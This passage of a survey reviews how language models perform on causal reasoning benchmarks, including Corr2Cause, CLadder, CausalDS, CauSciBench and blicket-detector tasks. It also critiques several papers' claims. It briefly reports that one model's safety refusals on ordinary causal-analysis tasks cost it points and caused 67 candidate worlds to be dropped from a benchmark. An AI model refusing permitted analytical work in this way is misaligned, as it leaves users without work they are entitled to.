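| Swedish buses | 11 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| COVID-19, complications | 63 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.07 |

On Asia, a standard graph about lung disease, the same prompting method scored 0.93. Contamination probably explains part of the difference, but the new graphs are also less clear-cut. The Alzheimer's graph contains every arrow that at least two of five experts proposed, and the experts disagreed a good deal. When Srivastava and colleagues tried GPT-4 Turbo, which was trained after the graphs were published, its scores were about the same as before. A graph that appears in only a handful of papers may be too rare to memorize, which would fit Feng and colleagues' findings about frequency.

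### Recall as a source of causal knowledge

Even if every correct answer came from recall, the answers would still be useful. Hardly anyone who knows that smoking causes lung cancer has analyzed the evidence. Srivastava and colleagues, one of whom co-wrote the 2023 GPT-4 study, point out that most scientific studies mix familiar variables with new ones. A model that can only recall established facts could fill in the causal links among the familiar variables.

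*Using GPT-4 to guide causal machine learning* (Constantinou, Kitson and Zanga, 2024) tested GPT-4 by giving it only variable labels. Questionnaire respondents rated its causal graphs as the most accurate, slightly ahead of graphs by domain experts and far ahead of those that algorithms learned from data. Such ratings favor plausible graphs, which a model trained on human writing tends to produce. Still, adding GPT-4's suggestions to the algorithms brought their graphs closer to the experts' graphs.

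In the combination in the table above, the language model similarly proposes arrows, and PC then runs as usual, except that it cannot delete a proposed link or change its direction. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support*, object to this kind of method. They would let a language model suggest where to search for a good graph, but would use only the data to determine which arrows it contains. They also warn that some favorable results come from prompts that include part of the correct answer.

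One of their arguments is that language models predict each word from the preceding ones, whereas a causal model computes each variable from its direct causes. This is unconvincing because the order in which a model produces words does not limit what the words can describe. People also have to put their words in some order to say "the ground is wet because it rained". Their concern about errors is better founded. If the language model proposes a false link and PC is not allowed to delete it, the link will remain however much data contradicts it.

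But their rule also has a drawback, because a remembered experiment can settle the causal direction when the data fit a chain and a fork equally well. A sensible compromise would be to let strong evidence override the language model's suggestions and to rely on them mainly where the data can't determine the direction.

### Evidence of more than recall

Three kinds of result would indicate that a model is doing more than recalling causal facts: it succeeds with unfamiliar variables, correctly predicts the results of new interventions, and revises its answer when evidence contradicts it.

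*Enhancing Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) examined unfamiliar variables by withholding either the data or the background knowledge from the prompt. On nine data sets, including the immune-cell measurements, GPT-4 Turbo scored an average of 0.69 with both, 0.70 without the data and 0.24 without the knowledge. The model evidently gained nothing from the data. However, a low score without the knowledge is not always a reasoning failure, because data alone may not determine the direction of a causal arrow. A fair test must supply enough information to determine the answer, as Corr2Cause does with variables labeled only with letters.

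Predictions about interventions are a good test only if the result can be checked and does not appear in any text. Chi and colleagues asked a model about an imaginary plan to turn railway stations into social hubs. They judged its answer, better access to public transport, to be irrelevant, but nobody had carried out the plan, so they had no result to compare the answer with. HPN-DREAM was a better test because predictions could be checked against the withheld results of a drug experiment.

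Feng and colleagues came closest to testing whether models revise their beliefs. They had GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model in mid-2024, write scenarios that weaken 100 well-supported causal relations, and human annotators checked the scenarios. For example, light rain in a city with good drainage weakens the claim that rain causes flooding. GPT-4o itself affirmed 98% of the relations without a scenario and 60% with one. The much smaller Llama 3 8B went from 88% to 14%. The larger drop isn't necessarily better, because a scenario can weaken a causal relation without eliminating it, and a model that treated everything in its prompt as true would change its answers most. A test of revision therefore also has to include weak or misleading evidence that should leave the answer unchanged.

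## Causal inference from stated premises with unfamiliar variables

*Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced Corr2Cause, a test that uses letters as variables so that a language model cannot answer by recalling what causes what. Each question lists which of two to six variables are correlated and which are independent, followed by a causal claim about two of them. The model must say whether the claim follows.

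The premises rule out hidden variables and state the independences outright, so the model doesn't have to estimate anything from noisy data. It only has to do the deductive part of causal discovery, which the PC algorithm carries out after its independence tests.

The correct answer is "yes" only if the claim holds in every graph of the Markov equivalence class. For example, if the premises fit both the chain A → B → C and the fork A ← B → C, the answer to "A directly causes B" is "no". A "no" means only that the claim does not follow from the premises, not that it is false.

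### One question worked by hand

Sun, Nogueira and colleagues (2026), in *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction*, discuss a test question with five variables, A to E. A and B are independent. B and D are independent given A and C, C and E are independent given A and B, and D and E are independent given A and C. The other six pairs are correlated no matter which other variables are held fixed. The claim is that A and C have at least one common effect.

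1. Link all ten pairs, then delete the four that are independent under some condition. This leaves A–C, A–D, A–E, B–C, B–E and C–D.
2. A and B are not linked, but both are linked to C and to E. They are independent without C or E held fixed, so C and E are colliders: A → C ← B and A → E ← B.
3. B and D are not linked, and they become independent only when C is among the variables held fixed. C is therefore not a collider between them. Since B → C, the remaining arrow must be C → D.
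4. An arrow from D to A would complete the loop A → C → D → A, so the arrow is A → D.

These steps fix all six arrows. D is a common effect of A and C, so the answer is "yes". None of the premises states a common effect, and an error in any step can change the answer. Qwen3.5-27B, an open model from Alibaba, wrote 47,000 characters of reasoning on this question, wrongly deleted the link between A and D, and answered "no". It answered correctly when Sun and colleagues had it write down the graph first.

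### Early scores and the renaming test

About 15% of the test questions have the answer "yes", so a model can reach about 85% accuracy by always answering "no". Jin and colleagues therefore used F1 on the "yes" answers as their main score. One version of GPT-3 answered "yes" to every question, which gives an F1 of 26.4. GPT-4 scored 29.1, and the best of the 17 models scored 33.4. Giving the models worked examples and asking them to reason step by step did not substantially change the results.

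After training on about 200,000 similar questions, the best fine-tuned model, a version of the small language model RoBERTa, reached an F1 of 94.7. Its F1 fell to 67.9 when Jin and colleagues reversed the alphabet, so that A, B and C became Z, Y and X, and to 55.5 when they instead reworded the causal claims without changing their meaning. Neither change altered the logic of the questions, so the model had evidently learned to rely partly on particular letters and phrases.

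### Reasoning models on Corr2Cause

In *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation*, Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues (2024) asked models to work through the PC algorithm one step at a time, including each answer in the next question. This helped all five models they tested, and the results held up when they renamed the variables or paraphrased the claims. Most scores were still below 50.

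The large improvement came with reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar, 2025) put the whole algorithm into one prompt, then split it into four prompts that asked the model to find the links, find the colliders, orient the other arrows, and judge the claim. A small program turned each answer into a list for the next prompt. The table combines that paper's F1 scores with newer ones from Sun and colleagues, who used one prompt to write the graph in a fixed format and another to judge the claim.

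| Model | Single prompt | Graph written out first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023, no algorithm in the prompt) | 29.1 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 64.6 | 79.8 |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 66.3 | 83.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 77.5 | 86.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 85.4 | 87.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 85.4 | 88.6 |

The last three are small models by 2026 standards, so larger ones may well do better. Renaming variables also lowers scores much less than it did for the fine-tuned models of 2023. In single runs, Qwen3.5-27B's score fell from 73.0 to 72.3 with renamed variables when it answered from one prompt, and from 86.4 to 82.8 when it wrote out the graph.

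Several of Sun and colleagues' controls help explain the gain from writing out the graph. A second prompt alone isn't enough, since the model's F1 fell to 67.6 when it wrote its analysis as ordinary prose before answering. The model also uses the graph it is given. When the researchers hid the premises and swapped in a valid graph that implied the opposite answer, the model changed its answer in 173 of 192 cases. Most of the remaining errors came from building the graph, often because the model produced no usable graph.

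Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar found that errors appeared later in the process. O3-mini had an F1 of 1.00 for the links and 0.99 for the colliders, but 0.95 after orienting the other arrows and 0.84 on the final claims. The two results are compatible because they passed on each intermediate result in a clean format, while Qwen had to produce the whole graph in one go.

All these reasoning models received the algorithm in their prompts. When Sun and colleagues replaced it with only a request for a causal analysis, the two-prompt method's score fell from 86.4 to 36.2. The shorter prompt may also have left out ground rules, such as that a claim must hold in every compatible graph, so the drop doesn't prove that Qwen cannot find the procedure on its own. The high scores show that a model can carry out a causal discovery algorithm on unfamiliar variables, but they are little evidence of whether it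 would use one without being given it.

### CLadder and its nonsense words

Jin and another group of co-authors released CLadder in 2023. It gives the model a causal graph and asks the model to use it. According to *Causality for Large Language Models* (2024), CLadder has 10,112 yes-or-no questions covering all three of Pearl's levels. A typical question describes a few yes-or-no variables and their causal links, gives some probabilities, and asks, for instance, whether a treatment would make recovery more likely. *RE-IMAGINE* (2025) explains that a formal solver computes the answer from the graph, while templates turn the problem into a story.

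Some versions of the questions replace the familiar nouns with nonsense words, and others use causal links that contradict common sense. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) gave every version to GPT-5.5 with reasoning turned on. It scored 94.2% on the easy everyday version, 94.1% with nonsense words and 95.2% with links that contradict common sense. Recalled facts cannot explain these scores, since they would mislead a model on that last version.

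Renaming the nouns leaves other shortcuts in place, because every version uses the same sentence templates. Clarke and colleagues found that a solver can answer nearly all questions about average treatment effects by comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the question says "increase" or "decrease". In principle, the solver must first check the graph for confounders, but this rarely changes the answer in these questions. The collider questions have an even simpler shortcut, because the answer to whether one cause affects the other is always "no".

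They trained a random forest, a simple classifier that combines many decision trees, to measure how well such patterns alone predict the answers. Its inputs were features such as question length, the first few probabilities and the presence of certain phrases. The table compares its accuracy with that of OpenAI's models on 9,866 newly generated questions.

| Method | All questions | Collider questions | Counterfactuals without chance |
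|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 87% | 100% | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76% | 51% | 62% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 92% | 59% | 89% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 57% | 70% |
| GPT-5.5, reasoning | 95% | 95% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84% | 73% | 72% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning | 94% | 70% | 93% |

Clarke and colleagues conclude that the language models have most likely seen CLadder questions in training and learned their patterns. When they deleted the description of the graph, the background conditions or both, the accuracy of five leading models fell by at most 4.2 percentage points. The models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance after the researchers deleted probabilities needed for the calculation. Deleting "hard" from "hard-working" in one question lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy over 100 attempts from 100% to about 0%.

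These results show that a high CLadder score does not prove that a model used the graph. They are weaker evidence that shortcuts produced the score, because a model should beat chance on some questions even after the probabilities are removed. Some of these questions can be answered from the graph alone, because one variable has no causal path to the other, and common sense helps with others.

The scores by question type also fit poorly with the shortcut explanation. The collider pattern is the easiest to learn, and the random forest answers every collider question correctly, but GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning answers only 70% correctly. On counterfactuals where fixed rules determine the outcome, the random forest does no better than guessing, while the two newest models score above 90% with reasoning. If the models had mainly learned the patterns the random forest uses, they should do well on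 the same questions. They may have learned subtler patterns, but the large gains from turning on reasoning suggest they also calculate.

Clarke and colleagues also report that OpenAI's models, when asked for a one-word answer, all scored between 48% and 53% on CounterBench, a separate set of counterfactual questions with abstract variables. Four open models scored about 50% at first and between 59% and 72% after training on CLadder questions. GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning did equally badly, which is odd, especially since the latter answers similar CLadder questions well. A problem with the prompt, the scoring or the answer key could produce the same result, so researchers should check these before treating the low scores as a failure to generalize.

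### The kernel obstruction theorem

In *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, Roy and Parbhoo (2026) argue that failures on Corr2Cause are inherent in how language models learn. Their theorem is meant to cover supervised fine-tuning, preference training (which uses pairs of better and worse answers), and learning from the prompt.

The theorem concerns kernel predictors. A kernel predictor turns a question x and a possible answer y into a fixed list of features, multiplies each feature by a learned weight, and adds up the results to get a score s(x, y). Let B be the largest allowed length of the list of weights, treated as a vector, and κ the largest length of a feature vector. Suppose the feature vectors of the right answer y⁺ and the wrong answer y⁻ point in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 1 − δ. The theorem states that

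s(x, y⁺) − s(x, y⁻) ≤ Bκ√(2δ).

When B and κ are both 1, the right answer can lead by at most 0.2 if δ is 0.02, and 0.02 if δ is 0.0002. To guarantee a lead of γ, B must be at least γ/(κ√(2δ)), which grows without limit as δ approaches zero. Roy and Parbhoo argue that δ shrinks in proportion to 1/d² for graphs with d variables, because the premises get longer while the right and wrong responses differ only at the end.

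The proof has a gap because it does not account for differences in length between the two feature vectors. For example, if a single feature has the value 1 for the right answer and 0.5 for the wrong one, the directions are identical, so δ is 0. The theorem then implies that the right answer cannot lead, but a weight of 1 gives it a lead of 0.5. The bound holds if all feature vectors have the same length.

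Even with that repair, the theorem doesn't show that causal discovery is impossible. A model that picks the higher-scoring answer will be right if the correct answer leads by any amount. The required B also grows only in proportion to d, so going from 6 variables to 24 multiplies it by four. The argument also isn't specific to causes. "Yes" and "no" are equally similar endings to any question about a long document, so if the theorem ruled out reliable answers about causal graphs, it would also rule out reliable answers about whether a contract mentions a deadline.

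The main assumption is that the features stay fixed. This is approximately true in the lazy regime, where training changes a network's weights so little that its features hardly change. Roy and Parbhoo assume that fine-tuning stays in this regime and keeps B bounded. They acknowledge that networks outside the lazy regime learn new features, which might remove the obstruction.

Their opening illustration is also mistaken. They say that the chain V₁ → V₂ → V₃ and the fork V₁ ← V₂ → V₃ have identical premises but require opposite answers, and that the two graphs are not Markov equivalent. The graphs are Markov equivalent, and under Corr2Cause's rule the same premises and claim always have the same answer, so failing to tell the two graphs apart isn't a flaw in training.

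The theorem also doesn't explain the renaming results. Reversing the alphabet leaves the right and wrong answers as similar to each other as before, so the bound doesn't predict the fall in RoBERTa's F1 from 94.7 to 67.9. Reliance on particular letters explains it better. That kind of failure depends on the training data, and Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026) offer some evidence in *CauSim* that better data can prevent it. They trained language models on structural causal models written as computer programs, with meaningless four-letter variable names. The language models improved on unseen medical questions and on other researchers' benchmarks. Each question included the causal model, though, so the results show transferable skill at using a causal model but don't show that the language models can discover one.

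### A-CBO and the all-negative benchmark

Roy and Parbhoo propose a method called A-CBO that leaves the choice of graph to an ordinary program:

1. A language model reads the premises and proposes eight candidate graphs, which start with equal probabilities.
2. The program finds the intervention question whose answer should narrow the candidates down the most, such as whether D changes when someone sets A.
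3. The language model answers three times, and the majority counts.
4. The program raises the probability of graphs that agree with the answer and lowers the others, assuming that one answer in ten is wrong. It repeats steps 2 to 4 for up to 20 rounds.

The language model answers the intervention questions from the same premises as before, and nobody carries out an intervention. If the premises leave the direction of an arrow open, its answer is a guess. Repeated questions can lead the program to assign high confidence to one member of an equivalence class when the correct response is that the claim does not follow. The intervention questions also require a "yes" or "no" after the same long premises, so by Roy and Parbhoo's argument they should be just as hard.

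The guarantee that the method converges quickly also cannot be right as stated. For eight candidate graphs and a model that is right 99% of the time, the formula implies that one question gives at least a 92% chance of finding the true graph. But one yes-or-no answer can only divide the eight graphs into two groups, so the chance of picking the right one is at most 25% on average.

A-CBO nevertheless scored 93.2 on Corr2Cause with GLM-5.1, which scored 34.2 when asked directly. Roy and Parbhoo take this as proof that the model's own ability is not enough. The comparison is incomplete, because GPT-5.4-mini reached 85.4 from a single prompt that contained the algorithm. The official test set also has 1,162 questions, but Roy and Parbhoo report 7,524, which is the number of five-variable questions in the training set. The 93.2 may therefore not be comparable with the other scores.

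The extended benchmark has 18,000 test questions on graphs of 7 to 24 variables. In one comparison, A-CBO averaged 86.0% accuracy, while a fine-tuned RoBERTa averaged 52.2%, or 58.0% after preference training. But the correct answer to every test question is "no", so a program that always answered "no" would score 100%. The results therefore show that RoBERTa produced too many false positives on large graphs and that A-CBO produced fewer, but not that either method can recognize a valid causal claim. According to a separate table, 16% to 46% of the answers in the full data set are positive, depending on graph size, so a balanced test should be possible.

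### One-step answers, longer reasoning and code

The theorem applies least to models that reason at length. Its small δ depends on right and wrong responses differing only in their last few words. In the five-variable question above, a correct solution keeps the link between A and D, but Qwen's failed attempt deleted it. Everything that depended on this link then differed as well. Reinforcement learning on long solutions may also change a model's features, and Roy and Parbhoo don't show that such training stays in the lazy regime.

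The theorem does not apply to a system that writes and runs a program, as data-science agents like those in *CausalDS* (2026) can. Such a system could translate the premises into a list of independences and run the PC algorithm on it. Corr2Cause generated its correct answers with a similar program. The language model would then only need to translate the question accurately and choose the right tool.

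Much of the failure on larger graphs seems to come from answering in one pass without a reliable record of intermediate results. In a pilot test with random graphs of seven variables, Qwen3.5-27B had an F1 of 28.4 from one prompt and 91.9 when it wrote out the graph first. GPT-5.5 similarly rose from 70% to 94% on CLadder's counterfactuals with reasoning turned on. Each comparison used the same weights, so the model already had the necessary ability.

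Other failures look like limits of particular models. In 2023, GPT-4 still failed when prompted to reason step by step. In *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, the master's thesis behind the later paper, Kadziolka (2025) found that conventional models got much worse at finding the links as graphs grew, even when they explored several lines of reasoning or checked their own work. Size also matters. Qwen3.5-9B scored only 59.6 when it wrote out the graph, compared with 86.5 for the 27B version. Even the 27B version scored just 60.0 on a set of eight-variable graphs, so a model that writes out the graph can still have difficulty building it correctly.

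## Estimating effects from data and declining when no answer exists

A model that reasons correctly from stated premises may still fail to answer a causal question from a dataset. To answer one, an analyst reads about how the data arose, decides whether the data can determine the effect, chooses which variables to adjust for, and computes the effect with a margin of error. If the data cannot determine the effect, the analyst should decline to give one. CLadder does not test most of these steps, because its questions supply the probabilities.

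### When adjustment helps and when it hurts

Suppose a training program raises everyone's yearly earnings by $2,000. Half of all workers are skilled and earn $30,000 without the program, while the others earn $20,000. A coin toss decides who takes part. Participants then average $27,000 and the rest $25,000, so the difference between the two averages gives the correct effect.

The data also record who has an office job. All participants get one, but among non-participants only the skilled do. The job itself doesn't affect pay. An analyst who adjusts for it finds that, among office workers, participants average $27,000 and non-participants, who are all skilled, average $30,000. The program now seems to cut earnings by $3,000. Training and skill both affect who gets an office job, which makes it a collider, so holding it fixed makes the two correlate.

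When people instead choose whether to take part, the analyst may have to adjust for differences between the groups. If 75% of participants are skilled, compared with 25% of non-participants, the averages are now $29,500 and $22,500, a gap of $7,000. Comparing skilled with skilled and unskilled with unskilled brings the estimate back to $2,000. But if nobody recorded skill, the same gap could come from an effect of $7,000 and no difference in skill, so the effect is not identifiable, however many rows the data has.

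Such a study can still estimate the effect for some people if it has an instrument, which is something that changes who gets the treatment but affects the outcome in no other way. Suppose a lottery for free places raises participation from 20% to 60% and average earnings by $800. If nobody stays out because they won, the average effect on people who took part only because they won, called the local average treatment effect, is $800/0.4 = $2,000. People who would always or never take part might respond differently, so the average effect on everyone can't be identified without a further assumption.

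### CausalDS and its unanswerable questions

*CausalDS*, released in July 2026 and revised since, tests this whole task on newly generated worlds. For each world, a program generates a causal graph, and a language model gives the variables realistic names and writes a story about them. An automated audit checks the story against the graph. The program then generates a table of data from an SCM. In many worlds, it replaces some variables with noisy readings and reveals their true values in only 4% to 15% of the rows. The agent receives the story and the files. It can run code but has no internet access.

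The tasks cover all three of Pearl's levels. First-level tasks include predicting an outcome. Second-level tasks include drawing the graph, estimating an average effect and listing the variables an analyst must not adjust for. Third-level tasks include estimating a treatment's effect on those who received it, or how much of an effect runs through an intermediate variable. The developers know each graph, so software can determine which quantities are identifiable. If a quantity is not identifiable, the agent gets credit only for declining to answer, and declining an answerable question counts as a failure.

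In one world, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, irrigation increases soil erosion, and the unmeasured permeability of the subsoil affects both irrigation and erosion. The subsidy is an instrument, but it identifies at most the effect on farmers who irrigate because of it. The correct answer is that the average effect across all farmers is not identifiable, but most of the twelve agents treated it as identifiable.

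The table gives results for eight of the agents, averaged over three runs. The abstention column covers tasks where the agent should have declined or did decline.

| Agent | Realistic exam, binary tasks passed | Of these, answered tasks | Of these, abstention | Realistic exam, median numeric error | Hard exam, binary tasks passed | Hard exam, median numeric error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.1% | 96.3% | 95.8% | 0.084 | 90.4% | 0.155 |
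| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.4% | 100% | 60.4% | 0.186 | 65.2% | 0.275 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 88.9% | 72.5% | 0.223 | 69.0% | 0.437 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.7% | 96.3% | 59.2% | 0.140 | 64.5% | 0.232 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 73.5% | 98.0% | 48.0% | 0.149 | 83.9% | 0.140 |
| GLM 5.3 | 72.8% | 96.4% | 45.8% | 0.080 | 73.0% | 0.121 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68.6% | 82.5% | 52.1% | 0.103 | 85.4% | 0.125 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 59.2% | 88.5% | 29.1% | 0.267 | 47.4% | 1.022 |

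The realistic exam has 100 tasks, of which 34 are binary (pass or fail), and 16 of those 34 are unanswerable. An agent that never declined but got every answerable task right would score 53% on the binary tasks, so scores around 70% are less impressive than they look. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made little more than one mistake per run. Most of the others did nearly as well on the answerable tasks and lost their points by answering when they should have declined.

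Tasks at higher levels of Pearl's hierarchy were not harder. Astra passed 100% of the second-level binary tasks and GPT-5.5 passed 88%, while the other ten agents passed between 36% and 63%. Each of the twelve agents passed between 71% and 98% of the third-level tasks.

Across both exams, agents wrongly treated an effect as identifiable 796 times, including 502 times in worlds built around an instrument. They also made the opposite mistake in front-door worlds, where an unmeasured common cause affects treatment and outcome, but the treatment works entirely through a measured intermediate variable that the common cause doesn't directly affect. An analyst can estimate the two steps separately and combine them. On the hard exam, agents passed only 41% of these tasks on average, often failing because they declined to give an estimate. Many agents thus seem to follow the rules of thumb that an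 instrument makes an effect identifiable and a hidden common cause makes it unidentifiable.

Some errors with instruments are close to disagreements about convention. Claude Opus 4.8 assumed a linear relationship and so treated the local effect as the average effect. Kimi K2.6, an open model, worked out that the two differ but guessed that the graders would accept the instrument anyway. Nothing in the story supports Opus's assumption of linearity, though a human economist might well make it too.

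### Numeric errors and the hard exam

The numeric error is the distance between the estimate and the true value, divided by one plus the absolute value of the true value. For example, an estimate of 2.3 for a true effect of 2 has an error of 0.1. By this measure, GLM 5.3, an open model, was slightly more accurate than Astra on the realistic exam and clearly more accurate on the hard one.

The hard exam has 200 tasks, most with very noisy measurements and none from the first level. Noise damaged the estimates more than the decisions. From the mildest to the most severe noise, Astra's median error rose from 0.060 to 0.331, while its pass rate fell from 100% to 83%.

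GLM 5.3, Claude Fable 5.1 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had the best overall scores on this exam. Astra came fourth despite the highest pass rate, because the overall score also depends on margins of error and heavily penalizes overconfidence. For a 95% interval, the penalty is the width plus 40 times the distance by which it misses the truth. If the true effect is 2, an interval from 2.1 to 2.3 has a penalty of 0.2 + 40 × 0.1 = 4.2, whereas one from 1.5 to 2.5 has a penalty of only 1. Every agent's intervals missed too often. In three quarters of the misses, the estimate was good but the interval was too narrow.

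Safety refusals lowered the score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on the realistic exam. The model gave valid answers to only 35 of the 39 numeric tasks, and a missing answer to a binary task counts as a failure. Before assembling the hard exam, the developers removed 67 of 686 candidate worlds because those worlds triggered refusals from this model. It ranked second on the hard exam but fifth on the realistic one, so its realistic-exam score of 68.6% probably understates its ability.

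### What the story gives away

In 17 of the realistic tasks, agents had to draw the causal graph from the story, and they did so perfectly in 606 of 612 attempts. The story therefore contains practically the whole causal structure. A known algorithm can decide from the graph whether an effect is identifiable, and the developers used such software to produce their answer key. So agents that wrongly claimed an effect was identifiable mostly failed at a step that an ordinary program can carry out.

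Astra's near-perfect pass rate shows that it can extract causal structure from prose, apply identification theory and recognize when no answer exists. It is unlikely to have recalled the answers, because the worlds are new and its scores stayed stable when the developers changed the stories and variable names. But the score is not evidence of causal discovery, because the irrigation story mentions the unmeasured permeability and its two effects, while the documentation of a real data set rarely lists a confounder that nobody thought to measure. The exam also doesn't test whether an agent would notice that a story is wrong, since the story and the data come from the same graph. Nor does it test whether an agent would collect better evidence, which is the subject of *ACED-Bench* (2026).

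*Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested models with less help. Its benchmark, CausalPitfalls, has 75 questions on 15 common pitfalls in causal inference, each with a simulated data set. One pitfall is Simpson's paradox, in which a treatment can look helpful overall but harm both the young and the old. The easiest version of that question names the confounder and asks the model to adjust for it, while the hardest asks only whether the treatment affects the outcome.

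Ten models answered, either directly from the raw data or after writing code to analyze it. GPT-4o graded the answers, and three statisticians regraded 150 of them as a check. Writing code improved scores on every type of task and narrowed the gaps between models. Without code, the models did worst on indirect effects and on applying conclusions to a different population.

Removing the hints also makes the question partly a test of background knowledge. The data alone often cannot show whether a third variable is a confounder or a collider, so the model has to rely on what it knows about the variables, for example that a medicine cannot change a patient's age.

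Such background knowledge can also mislead. Du and colleagues simulated a drink that improved health in one data set and harmed it in another, and tested each data set with the drink named "HealthPlus" and then "UltraSugar". GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash called it beneficial under the first name and harmful under the second, whatever the data showed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet called it beneficial in all four cases. Each model was right in two of the four cases, the average expected from guessing. These models are old by late 2026, and the demonstration is small, but *CausalDS* has no comparable test in which the names conflict with the data.

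### Questions from published studies

Real studies seldom come with a story that specifies the causal graph. *CauSciBench*, which Acharya, Zhang and colleagues presented at the ICML conference in 2026, contains over 300 questions drawn from research papers, textbook examples and synthetic scenarios. A model receives a description, a data file and a question such as how education affects earnings. It has to choose a method and variables, run the analysis and interpret the result.

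GPT-5-mini's F1 for choosing the right method, averaged over four prompting styles, was 82 on both textbook and synthetic questions but 54 on real studies. Memorized textbook answers cannot explain the whole gap, since the model scored just as well on synthetic questions. Acharya and colleagues point to the larger number of variables, messier data and more complex designs in real research. Of four OpenAI models, o3 did best on real studies, with an F1 of 65. The four models identified the outcome at least 93% of the time but the right control variables only about half the time. Many answers defaulted to ordinary regression.

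The scoring of the final estimates is too strict for some questions. An answer counts as accurate if it is within 5% of the published value. In the education example, the published estimate is 0.132, so the tolerance is less than 0.007, but the study's standard error is 0.049. A model that used a different, defensible set of controls could get 0.12 and be marked inaccurate, although the data cannot distinguish the two values.

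*CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) scores the design and the estimate separately. It has 174 questions on 139 real data sets, mostly from political science papers and partly from textbooks. GPT-5.3 with reasoning chose the right broad strategy for 81.0% of the questions but got every detail of the design right for only 37.9%. Its estimates had a median error of 13.5%, and 83.3% of them fell within the reference answer's 95% confidence interval. It found a significant effect in the wrong direction in only about 1% of cases.

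The low figure for complete designs overstates the model's difficulties. Forty-four questions use a regression discontinuity, which compares cases just above and below a cutoff, such as candidates who barely won or lost an election. GPT-5.3 recognized this strategy in 95.5% of them but got the complete design right in only 11.4%. In 28 cases it called the result a local average treatment effect, while the label in the answer key was conditional average treatment effect. Economists often describe an effect at a cutoff as local, so the difference is largely one of vocabulary. Accepting the model's label would raise the overall share of fully correct designs to at most 54%.

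Other errors were substantive. GPT-5.3 left out necessary controls in 42 cases and included harmful ones, like the office job above, in 10. In 24 questions, all from one data set on home visits to infants, it treated the visits as if the researchers had assigned them at random, though the description did not state this.

The model's estimates were sometimes close even when it chose the wrong design. On problems that required adjusting for recorded confounders, it named the right strategy only 40% of the time, but its median error was 4%. On problems that required instruments, it named the right strategy 86% of the time, but its median error was 50%. A benchmark that graded only the estimates would have ranked the model as better at adjusting for confounders than at using instruments, the reverse of its ranking on strategy.

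*InterveneBench* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2026) removed the data as well. For each of 744 published social-science studies, it gave models the policy, its setting and the research aim. The models had to propose a strategy, variables, assumptions and checks without being given a causal graph. GPT-5.1 did best, with an overall score of 0.578 out of 1, and chose the same type of statistical model as the published study in 49.3% of cases. A system that divided the work among several specialized agents raised scores by up to 25.1%. However, the score measures agreement with one published design, and researchers often choose among several valid designs based on the data they can get.

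*CausalVerify* (2026) requires the model to commit to a design before it receives any data, which prevents it from trying several designs and keeping the one with the most plausible result. The benchmark then runs the model's code and checks the estimate. In a second condition, it replaces the model's design with the reference design, so any remaining error must come from carrying out the analysis.

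## Agents that choose their own experiments

The agents in *CausalDS* received ready-made data, but a scientist also has to decide which data to collect. This is a separate skill, because someone who interprets every result correctly can still spend the whole budget on experiments that reveal little.

Suppose exactly two of the four blocks A, B, C and D are active, and a machine follows one of two rules. It lights up when at least one active block is on it under the disjunctive rule, but only when both are on it under the conjunctive rule. Six possible pairs and two rules make twelve possibilities, and the experimenter can test any combination of blocks.

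| Blocks on the machine | Possibilities in which it lights up | Possibilities in which it stays dark | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 9 | 0.81 bits |
| A and B | 6 | 6 | 1 bit |
| A, B and C | 9 | 3 | 0.81 bits |
| All four | 12 | 0 | 0 bits |

Testing two blocks halves the possibilities, which is the best a yes-or-no test can do. Testing all four gives no information, because the machine always lights up. Testing blocks one at a time works well under the disjunctive rule, since each active block lights the machine on its own. Under the conjunctive rule, the machine stays dark every time, and all six pairs remain possible.

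### Blicket machines

Language models learn mostly from text about experiments that other people chose. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) showed in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that this passive training can still teach a system a strategy for experimenting, which it can use once it can act. Explanations in the training data were particularly helpful. The overall result weakens Pearl's argument that learning from records confines a system to association, at least for systems that can later run experiments. Lampinen and colleagues still expect training with real interaction to produce more robust strategies.

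Psychologists have long used machines like the one above, called blicket detectors, to study how children learn about causes. In *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models*, Kosoy, Liu and colleagues (2022) let children explore freely and found that they performed about 12 actions under either rule. In *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, GX-Chen and colleagues (2025) gave the task to language-model agents, which reliably worked out disjunctive rules but struggled with conjunctive ones. Adults show the same bias when they watch a fixed series of tests.

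Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, compared six models with adults who chose their own tests. In the conjunctive version, 67% of the adults found both the right objects and the right rule, and 94% did in the disjunctive version. GPT-5's rates were 92% and 100%. The other models had more trouble with conjunctive rules. DeepSeek's reasoning model, for example, solved every disjunctive problem but only a third of the conjunctive ones.

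Samiei and colleagues emphasize that even strong models generally fall short of the top human explorers. But they selected those people for their perfect accuracy, so it is fairer to compare the models with all the adults, whom GPT-5 outperforms as a group.

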